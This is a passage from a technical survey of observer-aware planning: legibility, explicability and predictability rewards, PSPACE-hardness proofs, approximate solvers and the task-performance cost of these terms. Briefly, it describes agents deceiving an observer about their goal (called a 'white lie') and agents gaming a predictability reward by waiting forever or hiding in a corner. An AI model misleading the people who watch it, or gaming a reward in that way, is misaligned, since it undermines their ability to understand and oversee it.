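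The two accounts differ, however, in how they treat plans the agent did not choose. Suppose the best plan costs 10, the agent's plan costs 12 and there are no other plans. With β = 1, the observer gives the agent's plan a probability of 0.12. If there are also four plans that cost 11, the probability falls to 0.05, although the distance from the best plan is still 2. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that the observer should be more surprised in the second case, because the agent has passed over more good options.

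In the 2020 version of the work, Sreedharan and colleagues tested this prediction by showing people two nearly identical maps, one of which allowed more plans to the goal. On a scale from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising), the 22 people who passed a comprehension check rated the agent's path at 8.2 on the map with more plans and 7.6 on the other. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04) but small, and it comes from one pair of maps.

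### One framework for three properties

The same paper models legibility and predictability with the same observer. At each step, she has seen some of the agent's moves, and the planner receives a penalty that depends on her current beliefs. Weights on the steps determine when her beliefs matter.

| Property | Penalty at each step | Assumptions that give the older definition |
|---|---|---|
| Explicability | Belief in the random type | One expected model besides the random one, and only the complete plan counts |
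| Legibility | 1 minus the belief in the true goal | No random type, and the true goal is on the observer's list |
| Predictability | 1 minus the probability she gives to the moves that actually follow | No random type, and the observer knows the agent's true model |

For predictability, the observer averages her forecasts over everything the agent might be:

$$P(\text{rest}\mid\text{moves so far})=\sum_{\theta}P(\text{rest}\mid\text{moves so far},\theta)\;b(\theta).$$

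An agent can therefore be hard to predict for an observer who does not know its goal, even if its behaviour would be obvious to one who does. The random type usually matters less here because it gives every continuation the same probability.

In this framework, explicability also limits legibility. Beliefs add up to 1, so the belief in the true goal can never exceed 1 − b(θ₀). After a left move in the example with equal priors, this ceiling is 0.47. An inexplicable plan is therefore also illegible, however badly it fits the rival goals. Earlier legibility planners had no such limit because they gave the random type a prior of zero, which is why they could produce extremely roundabout routes.

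Sreedharan and colleagues also tested this relation, using an office map with coffee, mail, a plant and a trash bin. They told people that the robot might have tasks other than fetching coffee or mail. One group saw a path that ruled out the mail but was a poor way to reach the coffee, and 27 of 30 people answered that the robot was going for neither. Of the 31 people who saw an efficient path, 28 correctly chose coffee. The result is strong evidence against assuming a closed list of goals, but weaker evidence for the random type, because people who answered "neither" may have had a specific goal in mind, such as the trash bin.

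An agent can be explicable even when the observer's explanation of its behaviour is false. An agent bound for A that first follows the best route to B would keep the observer's belief in the random type low while convincing her that its goal is B. Sreedharan and colleagues describe explicable behaviour that fits a false model as a kind of white lie. In a milder version, which they call a lie by omission, the agent considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one that best fits her expectations.

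### When the properties agree and when they conflict

Legibility and explicability favor the same actions when an efficient route to the true goal is a poor route to the others. They conflict when the efficient routes overlap, because the agent can then reveal its goal early only by doing something wasteful. In Miura and Zilberstein's maze, an agent bound for A would make the southward move that begins the legible detour with a probability of only about 0.08. An agent of the random type, which chooses uniformly among the nine actions, would make it with probability 0.11, so the move makes the random type more plausible. When Miura and Zilberstein added the random type and combined the two rewards, the agent still made a detour, but a smaller one.

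With explicability alone, the agent in this maze made steady progress towards its goal. The ordinary task policy was already optimal for explicability, as expected when the observer and the agent share the same model of the task. An explicability term makes more difference when the observer expects different dynamics, as with the lane-changing car, or when another observer term leads the agent away from its task. In the block-stacking task, it gives the agent a reason to stop repeatedly picking up the odd block R to show that it can.

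When the observer sees only part of the environment, the explicable policy can also differ from the most efficient one. Lepers and colleagues simulated a larger version of their grid with three goals, in which the observer sees only one row. An agent that is bound for the left goal and maximises legibility plus the task reward crosses this row at its leftmost cell. It returns to that cell several times before going on, because each appearance strengthens the observer's belief in the left goal. The explicable agent heads straight for the middle cell of the row, which is consistent with all three goals. An agent moving at random would be unlikely to appear there so soon, so the observer's belief that the agent is moving at random drops quickly. The agent then goes to its goal as fast as it can, and the observer remains unsure which goal that is until near the end. The explicable agent's total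 discounted penalty was 1.05, compared with 1.51 for an optimal policy that ignored the observer.

Explicability and predictability agree before the agent has moved because, as Chakraborti and colleagues point out, the most predictable plan must then be one the observer expects. After a strange opening that leaves only one way to continue, the agent can be predictable without being explicable. The two properties conflict when the agent takes a longer corridor to avoid an open room, because the detour makes its path easier to predict but is not what the observer expects.

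The conflict between legibility and predictability is the oldest of the three conflicts. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still introduces it with a robot reaching for one of two adjacent targets. Part of the conflict arises because the two objectives assume different observers. A curved reach may at first surprise an observer who does not know the goal, but then make the rest of the motion easier to predict because she no longer has to average over two targets.

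A planner can settle these conflicts with a weighted sum of the task reward and the observer terms. In the running example, suppose the initial probabilities are 0.1 for the random type and 0.45 each for A and B. The table uses the Q-value for the task and counts the observer terms for one move only.

| Action | Task (Q-value for A) | Legibility (minus Euclidean distance) | Explicability (minus belief in the random type) |
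|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −4 | −0.71 | −0.05 |
| Left | −5 | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Right | −7 | −1.16 | −0.20 |

With weights of 0.1 for the task, 0.6 for legibility and 0.3 for explicability, left scores −0.78 and straight −0.84, so the agent makes the detour. If legibility and explicability each have a weight of 0.45, left scores −0.76 and straight −0.74, so it takes the direct route. An action-predictability term would favour straight even more, because the observer's best guess is straight whichever goal she has in mind.

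The terms have different units, so equal weights do not mean equal importance. Multiplying all the task rewards by ten would change the balance unless the designer adjusted both the weights and the β that turns Q-values into beliefs. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* also uses a regularising factor to balance legibility against efficiency, and found that some planning domains left much more room for legible behaviour than others. Instead of weighting the terms, a designer can cap how much task reward the agent may give up.

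The task term also helps ensure that the agent finishes, which the observer terms alone may not do. In the maze with one visible row, the agent reached its goal with the explicability reward alone, but Lepers and colleagues had to add the task reward to the legibility reward. They prove that if every step before the goal carries a penalty of at least some fixed amount, however small, an agent that might never finish has a value of minus infinity.

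## Computing the policies

Value iteration stores one number for each state, the value of acting optimally from there. This is not enough in an observer-aware MDP (OAMDP), where later rewards also depend on what the observer has come to believe. In *Beyond Markov Decision Process with Scalar Markovian Rewards*, Miura (2022) calls such rewards *non-Markovian*, meaning they depend on more than the current state and action.

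If the observer updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the planner can repair the method by treating each pair of a physical state and a belief as one state, as in the legible MDP. The Bellman equation then becomes

$$V^*(s,b)=\max_a\Bigl[R(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s',b')\Bigr],$$

where b′ is the observer's belief after she has seen the step from s to s′.

The equation is correct, but there are too many state-belief pairs to list. Beliefs vary continuously, and even the number of beliefs the agent can bring about grows quickly with the number of steps. On open floor in Miura and Zilberstein's maze, a step can end in any of nine cells, counting the one the agent is in. Ten steps therefore allow 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) routes, which end in at most 441 different cells. Two routes to the same cell can leave the observer with different beliefs, and the planner then has to treat them separately.

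### How hard the problem is

Miura and Zilberstein prove that planning in an OAMDP with a Bayesian observer is hard in general. Deciding whether such an OAMDP has a policy whose expected reward over H steps is at least some threshold K is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size, with no limit on time. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any PSPACE-complete problem.

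The planner needs only modest memory because it can work through the tree of choices and outcomes one branch at a time. This assumes that the reward takes little memory to compute and that the horizon is not exponentially long.

To show that the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE, Miura and Zilberstein start from quantified logical formulas, such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that exactly one of them is true". Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. They translate each formula into an OAMDP that uses the observer's belief as its memory:

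1. The process goes through the variables in order. If the formula says "there is", the agent chooses true or false. If it says "for every", chance chooses, with equal probability.
2. The observer has one type for each variable and initially considers all types equally likely. Setting a variable to false leads to a state that she thinks is impossible for that variable's type, so her belief in that type drops to zero and stays there. Setting it to true leaves the belief positive.
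3. One more type drops to zero after the last variable, to mark the end. A dummy type that nothing can rule out ensures that the beliefs can always add up to 1.
4. At the end, the reward function treats each variable as true if the belief in its type is positive. It pays 1 if the formula holds under this assignment and 0 otherwise.

The best policy has value 1 exactly when the formula is true. In the example, the agent can see the value chance gives x₁ and then choose the opposite for x₂, so it always earns 1 and the formula is true. If the formula were "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ exactly one of them is true", the agent would have to choose before chance did and would earn 0.5 on average. The physical state records only the latest variable, but the belief vector holds the whole assignment, and n variables have 2ⁿ possible assignments.

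Finding the best *stationary* policy, which chooses an action from the physical state and ignores the belief, is NP-hard in an OAMDP even if every action has a certain outcome. In an ordinary discounted MDP, considering only stationary policies does not reduce the best achievable value. In the hardness proof, the agent goes through the clauses of a formula and picks a truth value each time a variable appears. A stationary policy could set a variable to true in one clause and false in another, so the agent is rewarded only if the belief shows no contradictions.

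Both proofs rely on an unusual observer, who rules out a type for good after one move, and on a reward that can be any logical function of her belief. So they don't show that legibility with a softmax observer and a distance reward is equally hard. The interactive POMDP, a broader model of agents that reason about each other, is harder still, and researchers consider its complexity doubly exponential.

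Lepers and colleagues prove that the partially observable version, the PO-OAMDP, is also PSPACE-complete. The same tree search solves it in polynomial memory, and it is at least as hard as the OAMDP with a Bayesian observer because any such OAMDP can be rewritten as a PO-OAMDP of similar size.

### Searching forward from the start

A planner that knows where the agent starts can ignore pairs that the agent will never reach. Miura and Zilberstein tried two methods that build a tree of future choices and chance outcomes from the initial pair. The first, AO\*, repeatedly extends the most promising partial plan and passes the new information back to the root. It returns an optimal policy if it never underestimates future reward. Good estimates are hard to find for observer terms, so Miura and Zilberstein ran AO\* without them.

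The other method, UCT, estimates values from random simulations. At each node n of the tree it tries the action with the highest score

$$Q(n,a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log N(n)}{N(n,a)}},$$

where Q is the average result of action a so far, N(n) and N(n, a) count the visits to the node and the tries of the action, and C controls exploration. Suppose that C = 1 and that one action has averaged −0.5 in 90 tries and another −0.8 in 10. Their scores are −0.27 and −0.12, so UCT tries the second action next in case its early results were unlucky. To estimate the value of a new node, UCT simulates the ordinary task policy from there. That policy requires no extra work, since the softmax observer model already needs the Q-values for every type.

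With limits of 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory, AO\* failed on some instances of the legible maze and of the crosswalk with an Aware or NotAware car. It did better at stacking blocks, where it could discard much of the tree. With up to 100,000 simulations, UCT improved on the task policy in every problem except the explicable maze, where the task policy was already optimal. UCT approaches the optimal policy as the number of simulations grows, but it does not measure how close it is after a fixed number.

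Longer horizons generally made the problems harder. They mattered less for the crosswalk with a Close or Far crossing, because the agent could change the observer's belief enough in the first few steps. The reported times exclude the time spent computing the Q-values.

In the communicative OAMDP (Com-OAMDP), which is also PSPACE-complete, the agent chooses a move and a message together, which makes the search tree wider. With nine moves and five messages, including silence, each node has 45 combinations, and UCT has to try each at least once. UCT therefore wastes effort on messages that are bad whatever the move, such as "blue" from an agent heading for a green goal.

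Miura and Zilberstein therefore split the decision into two levels of the tree. In one version UCT picks a message and then a move, and in the other it picks the move first. Once the message "blue" has a low average, the message-first version rarely tries it again with any move. Miura and Zilberstein compared both versions with ordinary UCT on 60 random mazes and 30 random recycling problems, with 10,000 simulations before each step. Splitting helped most clearly in the recycling problems. It made less difference in the mazes, and it did worse than ordinary UCT on only a few instances.

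### Why POMDP solvers do not carry over

Solvers for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs) have a compact way of storing values for infinitely many beliefs. They write the value function as

$$V(b)=\max_{\alpha}\sum_s \alpha(s)\,b(s),$$

where each vector α belongs to one plan and lists how much that plan is worth in each possible true state. The resulting function consists of linear pieces, so a calculation at one belief also improves the estimate at neighbouring ones.

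This form requires a reward that is linear in the belief, which an OAMDP's reward need not be. Even when the reward is linear, a piecewise-linear representation can fail. With two goals, the Euclidean distance from certainty about A is 1.41 × (1 − b(A)), which is linear. Suppose the agent in the running example cares only about this distance after its next move. It goes left, which multiplies the odds of A by 7.4, so the distance after the move is a curved function of the belief before it.

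| Belief in A before the move | Belief in A after it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | −0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | −0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.02 |

A maximum of linear functions never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Here that line passes through −0.40 at a belief of 0.50, but the true value is −0.17, so no maximum of linear functions can represent the value function.

The value function of an OAMDP is curved because the belief is the observer's rather than the agent's. A POMDP agent weights each possible future by its probability under the agent's own belief, and this weight cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule. In an OAMDP, the observer's belief has no effect on what happens next, so the denominator remains.

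Lepers and colleagues note that the value function can also jump when the agent does something the observer considers almost impossible. Suppose an agent bound for B can make a move that the observer believes an agent bound for A would never make. The move makes her certain of B even if she had given B a probability of only 0.001, but if she had given it exactly zero, no evidence can change her mind. The value therefore drops abruptly as her belief in B reaches zero. A POMDP agent with the same belief would consider such an event very unlikely, so it would barely affect the agent's value. The softmax observer gives every available action some probability, so this kind of jump can occur with her only if the types differ in what they can physically do.

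Predictability can cause another kind of jump when the observer sees only part of the scene, because the reward depends on her single best guess. If she is guessing between left and right and her belief in left rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the reward for going left changes from −1 to 0.

### A grid of beliefs

After the hardness result, Miura named approximate solvers as a next step. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) presents two such solvers. The first, grid-based value iteration (Grid-VI), divides the space of beliefs into a regular grid.

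*Planning in POMDPs Using Multiplicity Automata* (2012) describes a simple way to discretize beliefs in POMDPs. The planner replaces each belief with a representative of its grid cell and allows transitions only between representatives, which leaves a finite MDP that value iteration can solve. With grid spacing δ and n states, the grid has about (1/δ)ⁿ cells.

In a POMDP, n is the number of physical states, but in an OAMDP it is only the number of types. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 possible beliefs over two goals, 1,001 over five and 92,378 over ten. A maze with 100 cells would have 1,100 cell-belief pairs with two goals but more than nine million with ten.

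Simple rounding can also distort the observer model. On this grid, the belief of 0.88 after one left move becomes 0.9. A second left move would raise 0.9 to 0.985, which rounds to 1, and after that no evidence could make the modelled observer doubt A. A weak clue that should raise her belief from 0.50 to 0.52 has no effect, however often the agent repeats it. A finer grid reduces both errors but increases the number of pairs. Bonet gives a grid algorithm for POMDPs that comes within any chosen error of the optimum, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of states.

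Miura and colleagues' second algorithm, Grid-RTDP, uses the same grid but updates only part of it. It is a variant of real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), which simulates runs from the start and updates the values of the states it passes through. Heuristic estimates direct the updates towards promising states. *B³RTDP* (2022) describes RTDP-Bel, an earlier related algorithm for POMDPs that stores values for rounded beliefs in a hash table but has no reliable test for convergence.

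Miura and colleagues prove theoretical guarantees for their two algorithms. In their experiments, Grid-RTDP had good anytime performance, meaning it produced good policies even when stopped early. The existing approach had comparable anytime performance but has no guarantees, so the advantage of Grid-RTDP is its guarantee more than its speed.

### Closing in from above and below

For the PO-OAMDP, the planner must track the observer's belief over physical states and goals together, so a grid would be much larger. Lepers and colleagues instead adapted heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each pair it visits.

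Each simulated run starts at the initial pair. The planner picks the action with the best upper bound, then moves to the possible next pair that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty. It updates both bounds with the Bellman equation as the run moves forward and again as it returns to the initial pair. A run ends when the gap between the bounds at depth t is smaller than ε/γᵗ. This threshold grows with depth because discounting makes later errors matter less. The algorithm stops when the gap at the initial pair is at most ε, so the result is within ε of the best possible value.

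In POMDPs, HSVI uses the linear pieces to extend each update to nearby beliefs. Because the value function can jump here, Lepers and colleagues store bounds only for individual pairs and so lose this saving. They also had to find new starting bounds. The naive choice assumes the worst or best possible reward at every step forever. Their alternative splits the reward into a task part and an observer part, and uses a known policy π that reaches the goal:

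$$V^\pi_{\text{task}}(s)+R^{\min}_{\text{obs}}\,N^\pi(s)\ \le\ V^*(s,b)\ \le\ V^*_{\text{task}}(s).$$

N^π(s) is the expected discounted number of steps that π takes to reach the goal. The lower bound uses the worst observer penalty until then, and the upper bound uses no penalty.

For example, suppose the goal is ten steps away, each step has a task penalty of 0.01 and an observer penalty of at most 1.41, and γ = 0.99. The naive bounds are −142 and 0, while the new ones are about −13.6 and −0.1.

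Lepers and colleagues ran HSVI with ε = 0.001 and a one-hour limit. The new bounds generally gave better results at any given time, especially for legibility and explicability, although the naive bounds were sometimes ahead for a while. HSVI converged much faster on the predictability problems. Lepers and colleagues suggest that this was partly because their maze consisted mostly of corridors, which leave fewer trajectories to consider.

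The search can also end with a policy that never finishes the task. With action predictability as the only reward, the agent went to a corner and kept moving down forever. The observer thought the agent was somewhere else, where moving down made sense, and so predicted every move correctly. Adding the task reward solved this, as it did for legibility.

### Avoiding the search over beliefs

Some formulations avoid the larger problem by choosing an observer term that depends only on the current state and action.

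| Formulation | What the planner computes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Policy legible MDP (PoLMDP) | One MDP for each goal, then one with the legible reward | The observer's memory of earlier moves |
| Predictable OAMDP (pOAMDP) | The task MDP, then one with the prediction reward | Uncertainty about the goal, and an observer who learns the agent's habits |
| Corrected Q-values (Persiani and Hellström) | A correction to a policy the agent already has | Planning ahead for later chances to be legible |
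| Predictability as low path cost | The task MDP alone | The difference between one good route and many |

Value iteration solves the MDPs in this table exactly, without a grid or a tree. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* uses PoLMDP because it is fast and because Liu and colleagues' more recent method assumes that every agent in the team is legible.

If actions are deterministic, a planner can instead generate many complete plans and choose among them. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* uses an existing planner that finds one plan, forbids it, and searches for another until it has k plans that reach the true goal. For each plan, the method computes the observer's belief after every step and averages the resulting legibility scores. It then picks the plan whose average, minus a penalty for length, is highest. It scores whole plans because legibility can rise or fall from one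 step to the next, so a plan that starts poorly may still score well overall.

The method works with an ordinary planner but calls it many times. With 200 plans of 15 steps and four possible goals, scoring every prefix of every plan could take 12,000 calls, although plans that begin with the same steps can share some of them. The method also can't determine whether a better plan exists outside the k it has generated. In tests on nine standard planning domains, the chosen plan's legibility score averaged 1.31 times that of the lowest-cost plan when k was 50 and 1.54 times when k was 200, but the plans also became longer. With a small length penalty (a weight of 0.01), the ratio stayed between 1.13 and 1.18 for all three values of k, so generating more plans helped little.

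## What the added terms cost in task performance

A planner that optimizes only the observer's beliefs may give up any amount of task reward to influence them. When Miura and Zilberstein introduced the legible MDP in 2020, they remarked that a maximally legible policy can be arbitrarily worse at the task than an optimal one. A small change to the running example shows why.

In that example, an agent bound for A loses one point by going left instead of straight, and an agent bound for B loses three. Suppose the losses were 1,000 and 1,002 points instead, with the two values swapped for going right. The softmax observer would then assign almost zero probability to a left move under either goal. But Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, which is still e² ≈ 7.4 because the losses still differ by 2. The observer's belief in A again rises from 0.50 to 0.88. An agent bound for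 A therefore earns the same legibility reward for going left as before, but loses a thousand times as many points.

The observer draws this conclusion because she considers only goals as explanations. If she also considered the random type, she would attribute such a wasteful move to that. An explicability term therefore gives some protection, but it depends on what the observer finds believable and doesn't limit how much task performance the agent may give up.

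### Putting a price on legibility

The usual way to protect the task is to maximise the task reward plus λ times the observer term. With the Euclidean distance, going left loses 1 point of task reward and improves the observer term by 0.54, from −0.71 to −0.17. The agent goes left only if 0.54λ is greater than 1, so λ has to exceed about 1.86. In a weighted average, where the task reward has weight 1 − λ, the threshold is about 0.65.

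This calculation counts the observer's belief for one step only. If the agent has four more steps and none of them changes her belief, it benefits from the better belief five times, so without discounting a λ of about 0.37 is enough. A weight that produces sensible behaviour on short trips may therefore produce much larger detours on long ones.

The weight sets how much task reward the agent will give up for each unit of legibility, but it does not limit the total loss. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) raises this objection to earlier work on explicability, which used one parameter to balance two quantities measured on different scales. If that parameter is badly chosen, a robot may do what people expect even when it is dangerous.

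Maximizing a weighted sum can also exclude a good compromise. Suppose the agent had a fourth move, slightly left, that loses 0.5 points and improves the observer term by 0.2. At λ = 1.86, going straight and going left score equally, and the new move scores about 0.13 lower. At any other λ, going straight or going left beats it. A planner that had to pick a single move and could lose at most 0.5 points would choose the new move.

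The task term can also outweigh the observer term. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) compared the scores that several methods give to robot movements with human judgements. With the task term included, all the methods based on a summed reward gave scores that correlated negatively with the human judgements. Legibility increased as the robot moved along its path, but the task term subtracted more points as the trajectory grew longer. The task term had the stronger influence, so the total score fell as the movement became easier to read.

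### Limiting the loss

A designer can instead set a maximum loss and let the agent be as legible as it can within that limit. One way to do so is a *constrained MDP*, which maximises the observer term while keeping the expected task return above a minimum:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\text{obs}}(s_0,b_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_{\text{task}}(s_0,b_0)\ \ge\ V^*(s_0)-L.$$

Here b₀ is the observer's initial belief and L is the largest acceptable loss. The limit applies only to the average loss. With L = 0.5 in the running example, the agent can toss a coin before each trip and go left on heads, which loses a full point on half of its trips.

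Miura and Zilberstein point out a computational difficulty as well. The standard solution by linear programming needs variables for every reachable state, and in a legible MDP each combination of a physical state and a belief is a separate state. They therefore limit the loss at each step instead:

$$V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\pi(s,b))\ \le\ \delta\qquad\text{for every state } s \text{ and belief } b.$$

The planner can apply this rule before it begins its search by removing, in each physical state, the actions whose Q-value is more than δ below the highest. In the running example, δ = 1 leaves straight and left, while δ = 0.9 leaves only straight. With δ = 0, the agent picks the most legible of the optimal actions, so legibility does not reduce task performance.

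A limit on each step also limits the total. Let ℓ(s, b) = V\*(s) − V^π(s, b) be the total loss from state s and belief b onward. It consists of the loss from the present action and the discounted loss from wherever that action leads:

$$\ell(s,b)=\bigl[V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\bigr]+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\ell(s',b'),\qquad a=\pi(s,b).$$

The bracket is at most δ. If ℓ_max is the largest loss from any state and belief, the sum is at most ℓ_max, because it is an average of such losses. Therefore

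$$\ell_{\max}\le\delta+\gamma\,\ell_{\max},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \ell_{\max}\le\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, an agent that may lose up to 1 point per step can lose at most 100 points in total, and only if it loses the full point at every step forever. An agent that goes left once and then takes the best route loses just 1 point. But to guarantee a total loss of at most 1 point through this rule, a designer has to set δ, the loss allowed per step, to 0.01, which rules out the left move.

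The rule is also coarse in simple grids. Suppose each move succeeds, has a reward of −1 and takes the agent one cell up, down, left or right. Each move then brings the agent either one step nearer to the goal or one step further away. Without discounting, a move in the wrong direction lowers the total reward by 2, because the agent has to undo it. Apart from bumping into walls, any δ below 2 therefore allows only the shortest routes, while a δ of 2 or more allows every move. With the larger δ, the agent could move back and forth forever without breaking the rule at any step. The bound doesn't prevent this, because δ/(1 − γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

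All of these controls measure the loss in expected reward, so they protect people only to the extent that the reward function penalizes harm to them. In the crosswalk model, a collision reduces the reward by 1,000 points, so a limit of δ = 1 would allow an action that raises the probability of a collision by 0.001, and could allow another such action at the next step.

### A floor on the return from every state

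Hanni and colleagues apply a limit on total return to explicability. Their planner uses two MDPs with the same states and actions. One describes the world as the robot knows it, and the other describes the robot and its surroundings as the person imagines them. The planner looks for the policy with the highest return in the person's model, on the assumption that people expect behaviour that would work well there. In the robot's own model, the policy has to satisfy

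$$V^\pi(s)\ \ge\ \rho\,V^*(s)\qquad\text{for every state } s,$$

where ρ (they call it δ) is a number between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.9, the robot must keep at least 90 percent of the best possible return from wherever it happens to be. This is stricter than a limit on the average return from the start, because a policy cannot compensate for poor behaviour in one state with good behaviour in another.

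The ratio makes sense only when returns are positive. If the best return is −10, the rule with ρ = 0.9 requires a return of at least −9, which even the optimal policy can't achieve. In a task where the only rewards are penalties for each step, the designer would have to state the limit as a difference from the best return.

One of their test worlds is a path along a cliff. The robot can walk safely along the edge, but the person believes it might slip. The shortest route earns 94 points, and the longest detour away from the edge earns 90. Hanni and colleagues suggest using such figures to choose the limit ρ, here 90/94 ≈ 0.96, since a fall would lower the return far more than any detour. With ρ = 0.95 in a longer version of this world, the robot moved away from the edge, but not as far as the person would expect.

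In another simulation, the robot collects coins in a cave while avoiding a monster. The optimal policy collects two coins and stays close to the monster, but the person expects the robot to collect only one and stay further away. With ρ = 0.9, the robot collected both coins and took a longer path that kept it further from the monster.

The method was also tried on a real robot that fetches a napkin for someone at a table. A vase restricts its arm, so the best policy puts the napkin beside the vase, out of the person's way but far from her plate. With ρ = 0.85, the robot drove round to her side and put the napkin next to the plate. With ρ = 0.80, it first moved the vase and then did the same. The demonstration shows how a looser limit gives the robot more ways to meet an expectation, but it does not measure whether people found either version less surprising.

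To speed up the search, the planner discards any action whose Q-value is less than ρ times the best one. The Q-value is the expected return from taking the action once and behaving optimally afterward, so if it falls below this floor, no acceptable policy can include the action. A policy that uses only the remaining actions may still fall below the floor, so the planner has to check each policy's return too.

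Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) used a stricter threshold, 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − ρ), to guarantee the floor from the actions alone. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.9, each action must keep at least 99.9 percent of the best value. Hanni and colleagues object that this can discard acceptable policies. The factor 1 − γ makes the threshold overly cautious, as it does the bound δ/(1 − γ).

Checking whole policies takes a lot of computation. In a cliff world with only 16 non-terminal states, loosening ρ from 0.95 to 0.90 increased the exact search from about 2,800 policies to about 149,000, and its running time from under two minutes to an hour and a half. A greedy search that returns a single acceptable policy took about a second or less.

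### Agents that never finish

Task performance suffers most when a policy never completes the task. Lepers and colleagues prove that state predictability can favour such a policy, using the two-state world. The agent there can either wait or try to reach the goal, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. The observer expects the agent to try, because waiting achieves nothing. But since most attempts fail, she always predicts that it will stay where it is, and waiting guarantees that she is right.

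If the agent waits forever, this guess is always right and the value of the policy is 0. If it keeps trying, the observer is right until the attempt that succeeds:

$$V=0.9\,(0+V)+0.1\,(-1+0),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=-1.$$

The agent that does its job surprises the observer exactly once, and the other agent never does. Waiting is therefore the optimal policy. (The paper prints a reward of +1 for each step of the observer's version of the task, but the argument requires a cost.)

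Action predictability avoids this problem if the observer sees everything. She always predicts that the agent will try, so an agent that waits loses a point at every step and its value is minus infinity. Lepers and colleagues prove that the same holds in general without discounting. If an agent stays within some set of states forever, that set must contain a state where an agent doing its task would take an action that leads out. Each time the agent does something else there, it loses at least half a point, because the observer predicts its action with probability at most 1/2. State predictability also avoids the problem when every action has only one possible outcome.

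The guarantee for action predictability no longer holds when the observer sees only part of the scene, as shown by the agent that kept moving down in a hidden corner. For this case, the proof by Lepers and colleagues that an undiscounted agent finishes requires every step before the goal to carry a penalty of at least some fixed size. Negative rewards alone are not enough, because infinitely many penalties can have a finite total. For example, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to only 1. The legibility, explicability and predictability rewards can all come arbitrarily close to zero, so none of them meets the condition on its own.

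The remedy is to add a small penalty c for each step, for instance by including a fraction of the task reward. In the two-state world, any positive c is enough, because waiting forever then has a value of minus infinity, while trying, which takes ten attempts on average, has a value of −1 − 10c.

With discounting, a small step cost c may not be enough to make trying better than waiting. If γ = 0.99, waiting forever costs only 100c, because later steps count for less and less. Trying costs (0.1 + c)/0.109, which is lower only if c is above about 0.0101. The step cost of 0.01 that Lepers and colleagues use in their partly hidden mazes would be slightly too small here.

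Planners for deterministic tasks can rule out loops directly. For example, Kulkarni and colleagues' search for explicable plans considers only plans that never revisit a state and that stay within a cost limit. A policy for a stochastic task can't rule out loops this way, because a random outcome may return the agent to a state it has already left.

### Going back to be seen

Even an agent that eventually reaches its goal may spend a long time signalling which goal it is heading for, as the legible agent did when it kept returning to one cell of the only visible row. Each time it disappeared from that cell, the observer's belief in the left goal also rose, because an agent heading for the middle goal would probably have moved along the row to the next visible cell.

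The agent repeats the manoeuvre because the rest of its route is hidden and long. Any doubt the observer still has when the agent leaves the row will reduce the agent's reward at every step until the end. Suppose ten hidden steps remain, the current penalty is 0.3 per step, and going back once would lower it to 0.1. The agent would save 10 × 0.2 = 2 points. It would lose at most 2 × 0.3 in legibility and 2 × 0.01 in task reward on the two extra moves, or 0.62 in total. If only one hidden step remained, it would save only 0.2 points, so the detour would not be worthwhile.

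Lepers and colleagues observed this difference in their simulations. In a smaller version of the grid, where the goal is close to the visible row, the agent moves one cell along the row to stay in sight and then goes straight to its goal. This leaves the observer with some doubt, which the agent accepts because it incurs the penalty only once.

The agent's route also depends on how reliably the observer sees it. In another maze, two paths lead to the same goal, and the longer one has more visible cells. The agent takes the shorter path if the observer always sees it in a visible cell, but if she sees it there only half the time, it takes the longer path, where she is more likely to see it without it having to wait.

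### What legibility cost in the mazes

Lepers and colleagues compared the task value of these policies with that of an optimal policy that ignores the observer, estimating the values from 1,000 simulated runs. Each move reduces the reward by 0.01 and γ is 0.99, so a value of −0.13 corresponds to about 14 moves. The last column uses this conversion.

| Observer term | Task value when ignoring the observer | Task value of the observer-aware policy | Extra moves (approximate) |
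|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | −0.13 | −0.15 | 2 |
| Legibility, middle goal | −0.11 | −0.18 | 8 |
| Legibility, seen half of the time | −0.08 | −0.10 | 2 |
| Explicability | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Action predictability | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0 |
| State predictability | −0.13 | −0.17 | 5 |

Explicability and action predictability did not measurably reduce task performance. An open maze has many equally short routes, so the agents only had to choose the right one. The legible agents took longer routes, especially the one heading for the middle goal, which took about 20 moves instead of 12. State predictability lowers performance because the agent steps back to where the observer expects it to be.

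These simulations weighted legibility much more heavily than task performance. For the left goal, the legible policy gave up 0.02 points of task value and reduced the total legibility penalty from 3.99 to 3.44. For the middle goal, it gave up 0.07 points and reduced the penalty from 3.45 to 2.92. The detours were still fairly short because the agent incurs a legibility penalty at every step until it reaches the goal. A longer route therefore adds to the total penalty even when the task penalty for each move is small.

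The optimal policy is the right baseline for measuring lost task performance, since a designer could have used it instead. Lepers and colleagues also report the softmax policy that the observer expects, which makes occasional random moves. Its task value was −0.20 for both the left and the middle goal, so the legible policies would seem to improve task performance if compared with it.

Predictability also reduces task performance only slightly when the observer sees everything. In Lepers and colleagues' earlier study, the predictable agent took a longer path in only two of the seven mazes, by two steps each.

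### What legibility cost in nine planning domains

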